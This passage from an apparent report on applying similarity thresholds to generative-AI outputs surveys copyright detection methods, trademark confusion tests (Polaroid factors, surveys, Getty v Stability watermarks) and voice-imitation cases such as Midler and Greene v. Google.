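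Literal copying rose from 0.2% of cases with the smaller Llama 3 model to 10.5% with the larger one, and character copying rose from 4.5% to 15.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 copied less wording than GPT-3.5 but more content. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that stops a model from producing n-grams found in the protected books. It reduced literal copying but not the copying of events and characters, which a developer who measured only n-grams would have missed.

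When people checked a sample of the automatic results, the program scored 0.76 for events and 0.96 for characters on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. These people judged whether an event or character appeared in a story, which is much easier than judging whether the story infringes. The researchers also chose the cutoffs of five events and three characters themselves. A first name is enough for a character match, so an unrelated boy called Harry would count as one match with *Harry Potter*.

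### Language models as judges

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a model that can read pictures and text, to imitate how a court would apply the abstraction, filtration and comparison test from *Altai*. The model describes two pictures in terms of elements such as composition and color, then removes common or functional elements. Three copies of the model are shown examples scored by people, and each scores the similarity of what remains. Each copy then reads the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own, for up to five rounds. Another copy gives the final score.

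The researchers compared CopyJudge with five other methods on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated from 0 to 5, treating ratings of 4 or 5 as infringement. They also made two smaller sets of pictures based on well-known cartoon characters and artworks, and they judged half of the pictures in each set to be infringing. The percentages below show the share of pairs each method classified correctly.

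| Method | Rated pairs | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD, an embedding for finding altered copies | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb, trained on similar rated pairs | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The figures for pixel differences overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues set each method's threshold to maximize its F1 score, and for artworks, pixel differences at that threshold flagged every picture. CopyJudge beat SSCD on the artworks by only two pictures out of 60. Its clearest advantage is on cartoon characters, where a generator can draw the same character in a new pose that shares few pixels with the original.

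CopyJudge can also guide a second model that rewrites prompts until the score falls. On 200 prompts that made an image model reproduce memorized pictures, the average score dropped from 0.869 to 0.468. This result should be read with some caution because CopyJudge both guided the changes and graded them. The team also reversed the procedure to find prompts that produce infringing pictures.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes a newer system that applies EU law to literature. The system divides each comparison into questions about features such as narrative voice, characters, plot and the order of scenes, and a language model answers each question on a five-level scale. Other parts of the system check for exceptions, including parody and quotation. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate how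 the system's scores relate to findings of infringement.

Scharrenberg and Sun tested Llama 3.2 models on translations of historical Dutch literature. The models' writing somewhat resembled these works even before the researchers trained the models on them. The similarity rose after this training and partly fell back after the researchers used a method meant to make the models forget the works. The initial similarity matters for any rule with a causal condition. Some of it may come from works in Llama's original training data, but some probably comes from ordinary storytelling, and a score computed from the two texts cannot separate these causes.

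### How much the original helps

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, take a different approach. They measure how much easier it is to produce the disputed work y with the original work x than without it. The plaintiff writes the cheapest program she can find that produces y from x. The defendant does the same without the protected parts of x. Both may freely use agreed background material, such as facts and works in the public domain. Then

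> derivation similarity = cost of the defendant's program − cost of the plaintiff's program

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Without the running-time term, a defendant could submit a short program that tries every possible text until it finds the right one.

Suppose y is an exact copy of x, a 300-character poem, and ignore running time. At one bit per character, the defendant's program needs about 300 bits to produce the poem, while the plaintiff's needs perhaps 20 bits to encode "copy x", so the derivation similarity is about 280 bits. If the copier had reversed the order of the lines, the plaintiff could add an instruction of perhaps 30 bits, and the similarity would still be about 250, but the edit distance would increase greatly. Scheffler and colleagues also object that edit distance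 treats a copied novel and a copied list of facts alike. Their measure distinguishes the two because it treats facts as background. In *Feist*, both programs could look up the telephone listings without adding to their length, so access to Rural's directory would shorten the plaintiff's program very little.

The framework gives the same results as the courts in several well-known cases. This is encouraging, but Scheffler and colleagues knew the outcomes when they decided what to treat as background, and that decision largely determines the results. A defendant might also try to cheat by splitting the poem into two random-looking strings that produce it when combined, then asking to include both as background. The researchers rely on the plaintiff to object.

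No program can compute the theoretical minimum in general, so a court would have to use the best programs the two sides had found. It would also have to choose the cutoff, because the framework produces only a number. The number measures how useful the original would have been, so it does not show whether anyone used the original. Learned Hand's imaginary poet, who wrote Keats's ode without ever having known it, would get the same score as someone who copied it from a book.

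### A threshold that depends on originality

The right cutoff also varies from work to work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) explains that American law gives "thin" protection to works with little original expression and "thick" protection to works with a lot. A standard product photograph is protected only against near-exact copying, so another photographer may take a very similar picture of the same bottle. A novel is protected even against substantial rewording if the new text takes its distinctive characters and structure. Protection can also change over time, as when an element loses it by becoming standard in a genre or a character gains it by becoming more fully developed.

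In the general formula, the single threshold t should therefore become t(c), with a lower value for more original references. To use this, someone has to measure originality. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, define the originality of a work c as its average distance from other works of the same kind:

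> Originality(c | x) = average of d(c, y) over works y drawn from P(y | x)

Here x is a description of the kind of work, P(y | x) is the distribution of works that fit the description, and d is a distance, such as 1 minus cosine similarity. Mickey Mouse is highly original by this definition because he is far from most pictures of "a mouse". Nobody has the true distribution of all pictures of mice, so Chiba-Okabe and Su use an image generator to approximate it. They give it the description, draw n pictures y₁ to yₙ, and compute

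> estimated originality = [d(c, y₁) + … + d(c, yₙ)] ÷ n

The paper gives no formula for the threshold, but an invented example can show how one would work. Suppose Mickey Mouse has an originality of 0.6 and a plain drawing of a mouse has 0.2, and the rule sets t(c) = 1 − originality ÷ 2. The threshold is then 0.7 for Mickey and 0.9 for the plain drawing. An output with a similarity of 0.8 to both would break the rule for Mickey but not for the plain drawing.

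Chiba-Okabe and Su tested the estimate on one picture of Mario and one of Winnie the Pooh. They used the image model SDXL, five descriptions of each character and 40 generated pictures per estimate. Both characters usually scored higher than typical outputs of the model, especially with a broad description such as "a bear". A character's score fell when the description mentioned more of its features, because the generated pictures looked more like the character. In a lawsuit over Mario, the plaintiff would therefore argue for a description like "a mustachioed character", and the defendant for one that includes the red hat, overalls and white gloves.

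The estimate failed for the description "an Italian plumber". The model associated those words so strongly with Mario that it mostly drew him, which made Mario look unoriginal. This is a serious problem for the method because the most famous characters are the most likely both to distort a model in this way and to end up in court. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) suggests that courts and copyright offices could use generative models to identify generic elements. They would first have to make sure that the model did not default to one protected work.

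### Making outputs more generic

The same calculation can make outputs safer. A model generates several pictures for a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the smallest average distance from the others:

> y_generic = the yᵢ with the lowest average d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all the other pictures yⱼ

Chiba-Okabe and Su use the term "genericization" for generating many pictures and choosing the most typical one. If one of 40 pictures of a character with a mustache happens to look like Mario, it will usually be unlike the rest, and the program will discard it. In their tests, the pictures most similar to Mario and Pooh mostly disappeared. But if the user types "Mario", nearly all the pictures will show him, and the most typical one may be the worst choice.

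Their practical version, PREGen, therefore changes the prompt first. GPT-4 rewrites it without the character's name and then writes 20 variations. The image model makes one picture from each variation, using a "negative prompt" that lists things to avoid, including the character's name. PREGen outputs the most typical of the 20. The standard method used for comparison rewrites the prompt once and uses the same kind of negative prompt.

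The researchers ran both methods on 50 well-known characters. Some prompts contained only the character's name, and others described the character in about 50 words without the name. They used GPT-4o to check whether the character appeared in the result. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Image model | Prompt | Characters produced with no safeguard (out of 50) | Standard method | PREGen |
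|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | Name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | Name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | Name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5 | Description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| PixArt-α | Description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | Description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewriting the prompt and adding the negative prompt. When users type names, PREGen cuts the remaining cases by half or more, but that is often only one or two characters out of 50. In the test, both methods also received the correct name to avoid. An earlier study found that a language model can usually supply that name for famous characters, but it would have much more trouble with a little-known illustrator's fox.

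The pictures also follow the user's request less closely. When the prompts were names, SDXL's score on an automatic measure of how well a picture matches the original prompt fell from 0.757 with no safeguard to 0.495 with the standard method and 0.408 with PREGen. Some loss is unavoidable, since a person who types "Mario" wants that character. But scores also fell for Playground and PixArt-α when the prompts were descriptions, where the user may have wanted only an original plumber character. The program also makes 20 pictures for each request and throws away 19. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn that always choosing the most typical picture could strengthen a model's stereotypes about people.

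### Do the scores agree with people?

Many of these methods depend on embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well embeddings match human impressions of similarity. It used 90 pairs of chatbot answers from the data Jiang and colleagues collected for *Artificial Hivemind*. Eight people rated the pairs from 1 to 5, three people to each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately in a second round.

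The researchers then compared these ratings with automatic scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Embeddings of whole answers had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of shared wording, reached 0.538 and 0.525. Embeddings had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which could easily be due to chance. Checking whether both answers used lists gave a correlation of 0.590 with those ratings.

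One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people rated their similarity 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Copyright does not protect ideas, and a high embedding score may show only that two texts express the same idea.

With 90 pairs, the differences between the measures of meaning are uncertain. The researchers also edited some answers to change their form while keeping their meaning, which probably made embeddings seem worse at measuring similarity of form than they would with ordinary answers. The raters judged chatbot answers, so the results may not apply to disputed novels.

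The choice of similarity measure can change a study's conclusion. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 language models on a scale where 1 means that answers from two different models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more similar than randomly chosen answers. The models scored 0.905 with embeddings, which compare meaning, but 0.341 with BLEU, which compares wording. The models give similar answers in different words, so someone applying a rule about ideas would find far more convergence among them than someone applying a rule about wording.

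### What a detector cannot decide

A company that wants to keep its image model from drawing a particular cartoon fox can use a detector for some of the work. The detector can score every output in the same way, show a reviewer the closest matches first, and apply a threshold without being affected by fatigue or a reviewer's preferences. It can do this only for references in its catalog, so someone has to add the fox, decide which drawings represent it, and separate what belongs to the illustrator from what is common to foxes in general.

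Someone also has to set the threshold. Testing can show that a stricter threshold would stop ten more violations and block 5,000 more lawful pictures, but whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed violation and a blocked lawful picture each cause. The illustrator and the company's customers will probably disagree about whether the trade is good.

CopyJudge learned from human ratings, and Qiu and colleagues used human ratings as their standard. Other people might have rated differently, so a score that matches the judgments of paid annotators may not match those of a jury, or of children who love the fox. Choosing the raters therefore also chooses the observer for the rule, even if the rule doesn't mention one.

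A similarity score cannot establish a causal condition, such as copying, because it doesn't measure how someone made the drawing or how often independent artists draw something so similar. A detector given only the two pictures also cannot determine whether the illustrator sold the company a license.

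## Trademark, where similarity is judged by its effect on buyers

In the late 1960s, a Californian boat builder named Nescher began selling fast boats under the name Sleekcraft. He did not know that another company already sold family boats called Slickcraft. AMF, the owner of Slickcraft, sued him. In *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979), the Ninth Circuit accepted that he had chosen his name innocently but still found infringement. In a copyright case, independent creation would have been a complete defense.

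Trademark law does not require proof of copying because the wrong it addresses is the effect on buyers. American courts ask whether there is a likelihood of confusion, meaning that an appreciable number of ordinarily careful buyers would probably be mistaken about who makes, sponsors or approves the goods. They ask much the same when an imitation of a performer suggests a false endorsement. A buyer who mistakes one company's product for another's is misled whether the names are similar through copying or by chance. The business that used its name first usually has the better right, and a later one must avoid a name similar enough to confuse buyers.

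Innocence still matters in some cases. Under an old American rule, a business that adopted a name in good faith in a distant part of the country, before the other owner registered it, may keep using the name there. Nescher's good faith also affected the remedy. The court let him keep the name but required him to show his distinctive logo beside it in advertising.

In the general formula, then, the condition that y derives from c drops out. The similarity measure also needs a third input, the market m in which buyers come across the output:

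> The rule forbids y if some c in C has conf(y, c, m) ≥ t

Here conf(y, c, m) is the share of relevant buyers in that market who would be confused. Two names can look equally similar in every market but confuse buyers in only one.

### One pair of names in two markets

Courts rarely know this share, so they estimate it from a list of factors. The best-known list comes from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961), in which Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit named eight factors.

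Suppose that Veldora, an invented word, has been a brand of hiking boots for twenty years. A new company that has never heard of it starts trading as Veldara. The table applies Friendly's factors first to a Veldara that sells hiking boots and then to one that sells vacuum pumps to laboratories.

| Polaroid factor | Veldara hiking boots | Veldara laboratory pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the older mark | Strong, since the word means nothing else | Strong, but few pump buyers know it |
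| Similarity of the marks | One letter apart | One letter apart |
| Proximity of the products | They compete directly | Unrelated |
| Chance that the older company will enter the newer one's market | It is already there | Almost none |
| Actual confusion | Some customers return boots to the wrong company | None |
| Newer company's good faith | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of the newer company's product | Similar, so buyers have no warning | No useful comparison |
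| Sophistication of the buyers | Ordinary shoppers | Engineers who compare suppliers |
| Probable result | Infringement | No infringement |

The names and the newer company's good faith are the same in both columns. Real businesses often share names in this way. Delta is both an airline and a brand of faucets, and few people confuse the two.

The list is less helpful between these extremes. If Veldara sold tents, hikers would see both names in the same shops and might reasonably expect a boot company to make tents. If it sold energy bars, a judge could rule either way.

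The list in *Sleekcraft*, which courts in California and other western states use, is similar, but it drops the quality of the newer product and adds the marketing channels, such as the shops and magazines where buyers see the two names. A third list, from *In re DuPont* (1973), has thirteen factors and guides decisions on whether to register a mark. Its factors include how many similar names are already in use on similar goods and whether the two owners have made an agreement about their names. In registration, the comparison also depends on the goods the applicant lists. If Veldara applied to register its name for "footwear", an examiner would have to assume it might sell hiking boots, even if it made only ballet shoes.

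### Which factors decide cases

None of these lists includes weights. Barton Beebe coded 331 federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 to find out how judges use the factors (*An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, 2006). He found that a few factors account for most outcomes: the similarity of the marks, the defendant's intent, the proximity of the goods, actual confusion and the strength of the older mark. Similarity mattered most, and a plaintiff who lost on that factor almost never won the case.

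Judges also tended to bring the remaining factors into line with the result, which Beebe calls "stampeding". An opinion in which seven of eight factors favor the plaintiff may therefore rest on only two or three independent judgments. Opinions do not record the order in which a judge reached each conclusion, so the pattern could partly reflect cases in which the factors really do agree. Competing products, for instance, often share shops and customers. Daryl Lim's study of more recent decisions, *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022), also found that courts rely on a handful of factors or treat several together.

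Intent differs from the other factors on these lists because a buyer cannot see it. The usual justification for including it is that a seller who tries to confuse customers knows the market and probably succeeds. In Beebe's sample, courts that found bad faith nearly always found infringement too. That seems to give intent more weight than this reasoning supports, since a clumsy imitator may fool nobody. Judges may also be using the factor to punish conduct they dislike, much as the participants in Balganesh's experiment rated two images as more alike after learning that one was a copy.

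Intent to copy also differs from intent to confuse. A company may copy a rival's useful hinge, or name the rival in a truthful comparison, and still want buyers to know which company made which product. But deliberate infringement can increase what a losing defendant owes. The Supreme Court held in *Romag v. Fossil* (2020) that a plaintiff may recover the infringer's profits without proving willfulness, but that the infringer's state of mind remains an important consideration.

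### Measuring confusion with surveys

Instead of inferring confusion from factors, the parties can ask buyers. Two formats, both named after court cases, dominate.

In *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), the maker of Eveready batteries objected to lamps marked "Ever-Ready". Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked which company produced it, why they thought so, and what else that company made. Fewer than 1% named Union Carbide, but more than half named batteries or other products that Union Carbide sold. The Seventh Circuit counted those answers as evidence of confusion, because a person can believe that two products come from one source without knowing the source's name. An Eveready survey shows people only the disputed product, so any connection they make to the older brand has to come from memory.

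In the Squirt format, interviewers present both brands and ask whether the same company or different companies put them out. The format comes from *SquirtCo v. Seven-Up* (1980), a dispute over the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst.

The choice of survey format can decide the result. If only one hiker in thirty can recall Veldora unaided, an Eveready survey will find very little confusion, even if many hikers would recognize the name in a shop. A Squirt survey shows hikers both names, but it may create the connection it is meant to measure, especially if the products never appear near each other in real life. Experts therefore tend to use the Eveready format for famous brands and the Squirt format for less famous ones that compete side by side.

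Some people will name the plaintiff whatever they see. They may be guessing, or assume that the biggest company makes everything, or react to a picture of a mountain that any boot company may print on its boxes. To remove these answers, researchers assign respondents at random to two groups. The test group sees the disputed mark, and the control group sees the same product under a harmless name. If 30% of the test group and 12% of the control group are confused, then

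> net confusion = 30% − 12% = 18%

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 10% to 26%, and courts have treated the two ends of that range quite differently.

The net figure also depends on the control. Suppose the Veldora survey uses "Montara" as the harmless name and gets the 12% above. The defendant's expert might prefer "Valdura", which could confuse 25% and reduce the net figure to 5%. The plaintiff would reply that Valdura is too close to Veldora to be harmless. A good control shares everything with the disputed product except the feature at issue, but the parties often disagree about what that feature is.

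No fixed percentage of confused respondents proves a case. The Seventh Circuit refused to call 15% small in *James Burrough v. Sign of the Beefeater* (1976), a dispute between a gin maker and a restaurant. In *Mutual of Omaha v. Novak* (1987), the Eighth Circuit accepted a survey showing about 10% confusion over "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts. In *Henri's v. Kraft* (1983), about salad dressings, 7.6% counted against the plaintiff. Many older surveys had no control group, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with a net figure of 18%.

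The wording of the question also changes the answers. A respondent asked "Who makes these boots?" can say they don't know. "Which other company is this one connected with?" implies that there is a connection. "Did the maker need permission from another company?" calls for a legal opinion, which most shoppers aren't qualified to give.

The choice of respondents also affects a survey's results. When the owner of Domino sugar sued Domino's Pizza, its survey questioned women who did their household's grocery shopping in ten cities, eight of which had no Domino's Pizza outlet. The Fifth Circuit gave the survey little weight in *Amstar v. Domino's Pizza* (1980) because the pizza's main buyers were young, single male college students. Respondents who had never seen the restaurant had only the name to go on, and they associated it with sugar.

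Surveys seldom decide trademark cases. Only 65 of the 331 opinions Beebe studied discussed a survey, and only 34 credited it. Surveys may have more influence on settlements, which the study could not count because they produce no opinions.

### Looking for similarity in the brain

Each side pays for its own survey, so judges often see two contradictory surveys. In *From Scanner to Court*, published in *Science Advances*, Zhihao Zhang, Ming Hsu and colleagues (2023) looked for a measure that is harder to bias. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity.

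When a person sees two similar pictures in quick succession, the parts of the visual system that recognize objects respond less to the second one. The researchers showed volunteers pairs of product images in a brain scanner. They used the size of this drop to measure how similar the two products looked, so no volunteer had to give an opinion about infringement.

They then ran three surveys on the same products, one worded to favor the plaintiff, one worded to favor the defendant, and one neutral. The brain index matched the neutral survey most closely, and the slanted surveys departed from it in the expected directions. A scan could therefore help a judge decide which of two conflicting surveys to distrust.

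That is a narrower use than detecting infringement. The index measures visual similarity, whereas trademark infringement depends on what buyers believe about source. A logo looks the same on a boot as on a laboratory pump, so a scan of the logo alone could not distinguish the two columns of the Veldora table. The researchers also introduced the experiment's slant themselves, and an expert's bias may be more subtle. A well-worded survey gave similar results at a fraction of the cost, so courts might do better to commission one neutral survey than to use scans.

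### Watermarks that nobody asked for

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the English High Court applied the confusion test to AI-generated images. Getty Images licenses photographs and puts a Getty Images or iStock watermark on the previews on its websites. Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, had been trained on some of these previews and sometimes added a similar watermark to its own images. Getty sued for copyright and trademark infringement. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected what remained of the copyright claim but upheld a small part of the trademark claim.

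Getty first had to prove that each version of the model had produced a watermark for at least one real user in the United Kingdom. Smith accepted this for the earliest versions, partly because Stability had conceded that their watermarks were "non-trivial". For version 2 she accepted it for Getty's mark but not for iStock's. For the later SD XL and version 1.6 she found "not one jot of evidence" of this. Getty had produced watermarks in experiments, often by typing in captions from its own website, but there was no evidence that ordinary users did that. Both sides' experts agreed that it was hard to work out exactly how often watermarks appear, partly because this depends so much on the prompt.

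The comparison of marks then came down to four pictures.

| Picture | How it arose | The watermark | Smith's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Getty's experiment, using a caption as the prompt | Nearly perfect "gettyimages" | Disregarded, since no real user was known to prompt this way |
| Japanese temple garden | A real user of version 2.1 | Reads roughly "imaiges" | Not identical, but likely to confuse |
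| Spaceships | Getty's experiment on version 1.2, with the words "vector art" | Clear "iStock" | Identical, and likely to confuse |
| Dreaming | A real user, version unknown | Clear "iStock" | Identical, and likely to confuse |

The spaceship images counted, although they came from an experiment, because real users also typed "vector art". They also allowed iStock to win on another ground, because under British law using an identical mark on identical goods or services is infringement even without proof of confusion.

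On the other ground, Smith had to consider the "average consumer", a reasonably informed and careful person whom British judges use in place of a statistical sample. Confusion among a significant proportion of the relevant public was enough, and British judges can often decide that without a survey. She distinguished people who downloaded the model, programmers who reached it through Stability's developer platform, and people who used Stability's website, DreamStudio. She found that many of the website's users might think Getty had supplied the picture. The more technical users would know that the model had picked up the watermark from its training data, but many might still assume that Getty had licensed its photographs for training.

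The evidence for this was thin. It included a message to Getty from an American user who kept getting iStock watermarks and asked whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed the material. Stability objected that the user had more or less guessed there was no license. Smith thought that writing to ask showed enough confusion, and said the message matched her own impression.

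Stability also argued that its users were responsible for the results because they write the prompts. Smith replied that nobody wants a watermark on their picture, so only the company that chose the training data had any real control over whether one appeared. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that responsibility is less clear if a user asks for a particular mark by name.

The finding is narrow because every generated watermark is different. In an ordinary case, a court can judge a whole shipment by looking at one counterfeit label. Here, some watermarks might be too smeared to confuse anyone, so Smith confined her ruling on confusion to the three pictures and said it was impossible to know how many similar ones there were. After seeing a draft of the judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more, but she refused because it had made no argument about them at trial. She also dismissed Getty's claim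 that the watermarks harmed or exploited its reputation.

In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. She saw no real prospect of success because the company was mostly challenging her reading of the evidence. By then, Stability had retired all the versions concerned. It could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty got permission to appeal on copyright, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty would argue its case in the Court of Appeal that week. That appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains, and does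 not cover the watermarks.

### Borrowing the test for generated outputs

A large advantage of the confusion test as a model for output-based rules is that it forbids a resemblance only where the resemblance does damage. Veldara is allowed to sell its pumps, whereas a rule based only on the similarity of the two names would have to ban it from both markets or from neither. A company with a confusing output may also be able to fix the problem with a label or a logo, as Nescher did, without changing the output itself.

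This test is hard to apply to a newly generated output, which often has no market yet. An image service might draw a fox in a circle for a user who has not said what it is for. If the user prints it on a birthday card, nobody is confused. If the user puts it on a shoebox, and a shoe company already has a similar fox, the same drawing may infringe. The service cannot compute conf(y, c, m) without knowing the market m, and the user may not know it yet either. The market was unusually clear in Getty's case, because the watermark belonged to a seller of pictures and appeared on a picture that a commercial service had just delivered.

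A label does not entirely solve the problem. The first viewer may know that a picture came from a model, but people can share the picture without the label, and the next viewer sees only the fox. British law counts confusion among people who see a product after its sale. In Getty's case, Smith doubted that users would share pictures with unwanted watermarks, but they would share a good drawing.

The cost of evidence also matters. A survey with 200 people in each group makes sense for a brand that will be sold for ten years, but not for a picture that one person looks at for four seconds. A developer could instead estimate how often its model produces confusing outputs by asking people about a random sample. Getty could have tried something similar, since Stability held more than 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472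 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not insist.

Even if a random sample of 3,000 pictures had contained no confusing watermark, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence. In a collection of 243 million, that is up to 243,000 pictures. Whether such a rate breaks the rule depends on how confusion is counted. Surveys measure the percentage of people confused by one mark, but a developer has to worry about how many of its outputs confuse anyone, and trademark law has no accepted threshold for that. In the English case, one real user was enough for the claim to pass the first stage because Stability had not argued that the numbers were too small to matter.

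A deeper objection is that the law partly shapes the beliefs that count as confusion. Many of Stable Diffusion's users supposedly believed that Getty had licensed its pictures, because they assumed that a large company would not let others use its name without permission. If courts demand licenses for more uses, the public will come to expect them, and surveys will then find more confusion when a use is unlicensed. In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argue that mistakes about sponsorship should generally count only if they affect what people buy. This would tie the rule more closely to harm but make claims harder to prove. Getty might well have lost under such a rule, since users threw the watermarked pictures away.

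American law also lets the owners of famous marks object to uses that weaken the mark's distinctiveness or damage its reputation, even if no buyer is confused. An illustrator who loses work to cheap imitations has another kind of complaint, because her former clients may know they are buying an imitation.

Stability's engineers could deal with the watermarks without any of this analysis. During the development of SD XL, they complained about the marks that kept appearing, and one called the problem a "blocker for launching". The company removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and Getty found no real user of the released model who had seen a watermark. The engineers could aim to remove every watermark, clear or smeared, because no customer wanted one. The fox would have been harder to deal with, because some customers want it and it is forbidden in only some markets.

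## Rules against imitating a person's voice or face

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, a Manchester newspaper, printed a humorous sketch about English visitors to Dieppe. One of them, a churchwarden from Peckham called Artemus Jones, was enjoying himself with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said its writer had invented the character. A barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones, who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued for libel, and friends testified they had thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the verdict in *Hulton v. Jones* (1910). Lord Loreburn reasoned that liability depended on how sensible readers understood the words, whatever the writer had meant.

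A newspaper can reduce this risk by looking up an unusual name, but it has no similar way to check a face. In *O'Shea v. MGN* (2001), a newspaper ran an advertisement for a pornographic website with a photograph of a model who looked strikingly like the claimant. The English judge accepted that people who knew the claimant might think it was her. He still dismissed her claim, because strict liability for accidental lookalikes would place an impossible burden on publishers and restrict free expression too much.

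Unlike libel, the right of publicity lets people object to a commercial use of their identity even if it doesn't harm their reputation. Judge Jerome Frank, who also wrote the two-step copyright test in *Arnstein*, named the right in *Haelan v. Topps* (1953), a dispute over pictures of baseball players sold with chewing gum.

### Imitators who knew whom they were imitating

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, and her agent refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that Midler could sue. It described the wrong as deliberately imitating a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

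However, Midler's claim under section 3344 of California's Civil Code failed because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, and that section forbids knowingly using another person's voice in products or advertising. Midler had to rely on the common law, which judges develop case by case.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages over a snack commercial. The advertising agency had hired a Dallas musician who could reproduce Tom Waits's gravelly voice. The trial judge told the jurors that people familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, and that merely reminding them of him was not enough. Many statutes do not specify both whose perception counts and how close the resemblance must be, as this instruction did.

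The threshold in *White v. Samsung* (1992) was much lower. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that it was not her "likeness" under section 3344. But the court allowed her common-law claim because viewers would know whom Samsung meant, mostly from the game board. Without the board, the robot could have been any woman in a gown. Judge Alex Kozinski objected in a 1993 dissent that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

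The defendants in all three cases had the celebrity in mind, so none of the cases decides what happens when a resemblance is accidental. In *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court said that mistake is no defense to a common-law claim. That makes sense for a company that uses someone's photograph while wrongly believing it has permission. But a company that has never thought of the broadcaster in the invented case may not have used her identity at all, and the rule in *Midler* concerns deliberate imitation. Deliberate imitation in effect requires a causal link to the person imitated, though the defendant's memory of that person is enough, even without the use of a recording.

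### Greene v. Google

David Greene's January 2026 suit against Google could test this point. Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, and Greene alleges in his *Complaint* (2026) that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. He learned of the voice from journalists and from people who had heard it in Spotify's year-end summaries. One former coworker wrote that it "sounds very much like you", according to Media Confidential (2026). Google says it used the voice of a paid professional actor.

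The complaint quotes a reviewer from the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who thought the host sounded "eerily like" Greene. It also quotes a travel-industry reviewer who heard only the flow and cadence of a typical NPR explainer, which is weaker evidence because many presenters speak that way.

Greene gives two accounts of how the resemblance arose. In the first, Google trained its software on his recordings. He infers this from his fame, the closeness of the match and Google's ability to capture radio and podcasts. Copyright plaintiffs likewise infer copying from access and similarity. In the second, Google deliberately made the host sound like him, "regardless of the precise technical means used". This account requires intent but no copying of his recordings.

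Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that federal copyright law overrides Greene's state claims. Google (2026) pointed to the allegation that it had used "copies" of his voice, and treated the case as one about copied recordings. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back in July. He explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that the claims concern what NotebookLM produces, and that copying was at most a means of producing it. Copyright does not cover a voice, because a recording fixes only a particular performance and not the voice itself. Google argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer read that decision as applying to voice imitation in general.

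Breyer distinguished *Laws v. Sony* (2006), in which a singer objected to a sample of her own recording and lost because copyright governed her claim. Oddly, this distinction means that a company that plays someone's actual recording may be safer from an identity claim than one that imitates the voice and copies nothing.

In October, Coats reported, a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, which is an argument that the alleged facts, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim. The judge let Greene's case continue without deciding whose voice it is or whether Google intended a resemblance.

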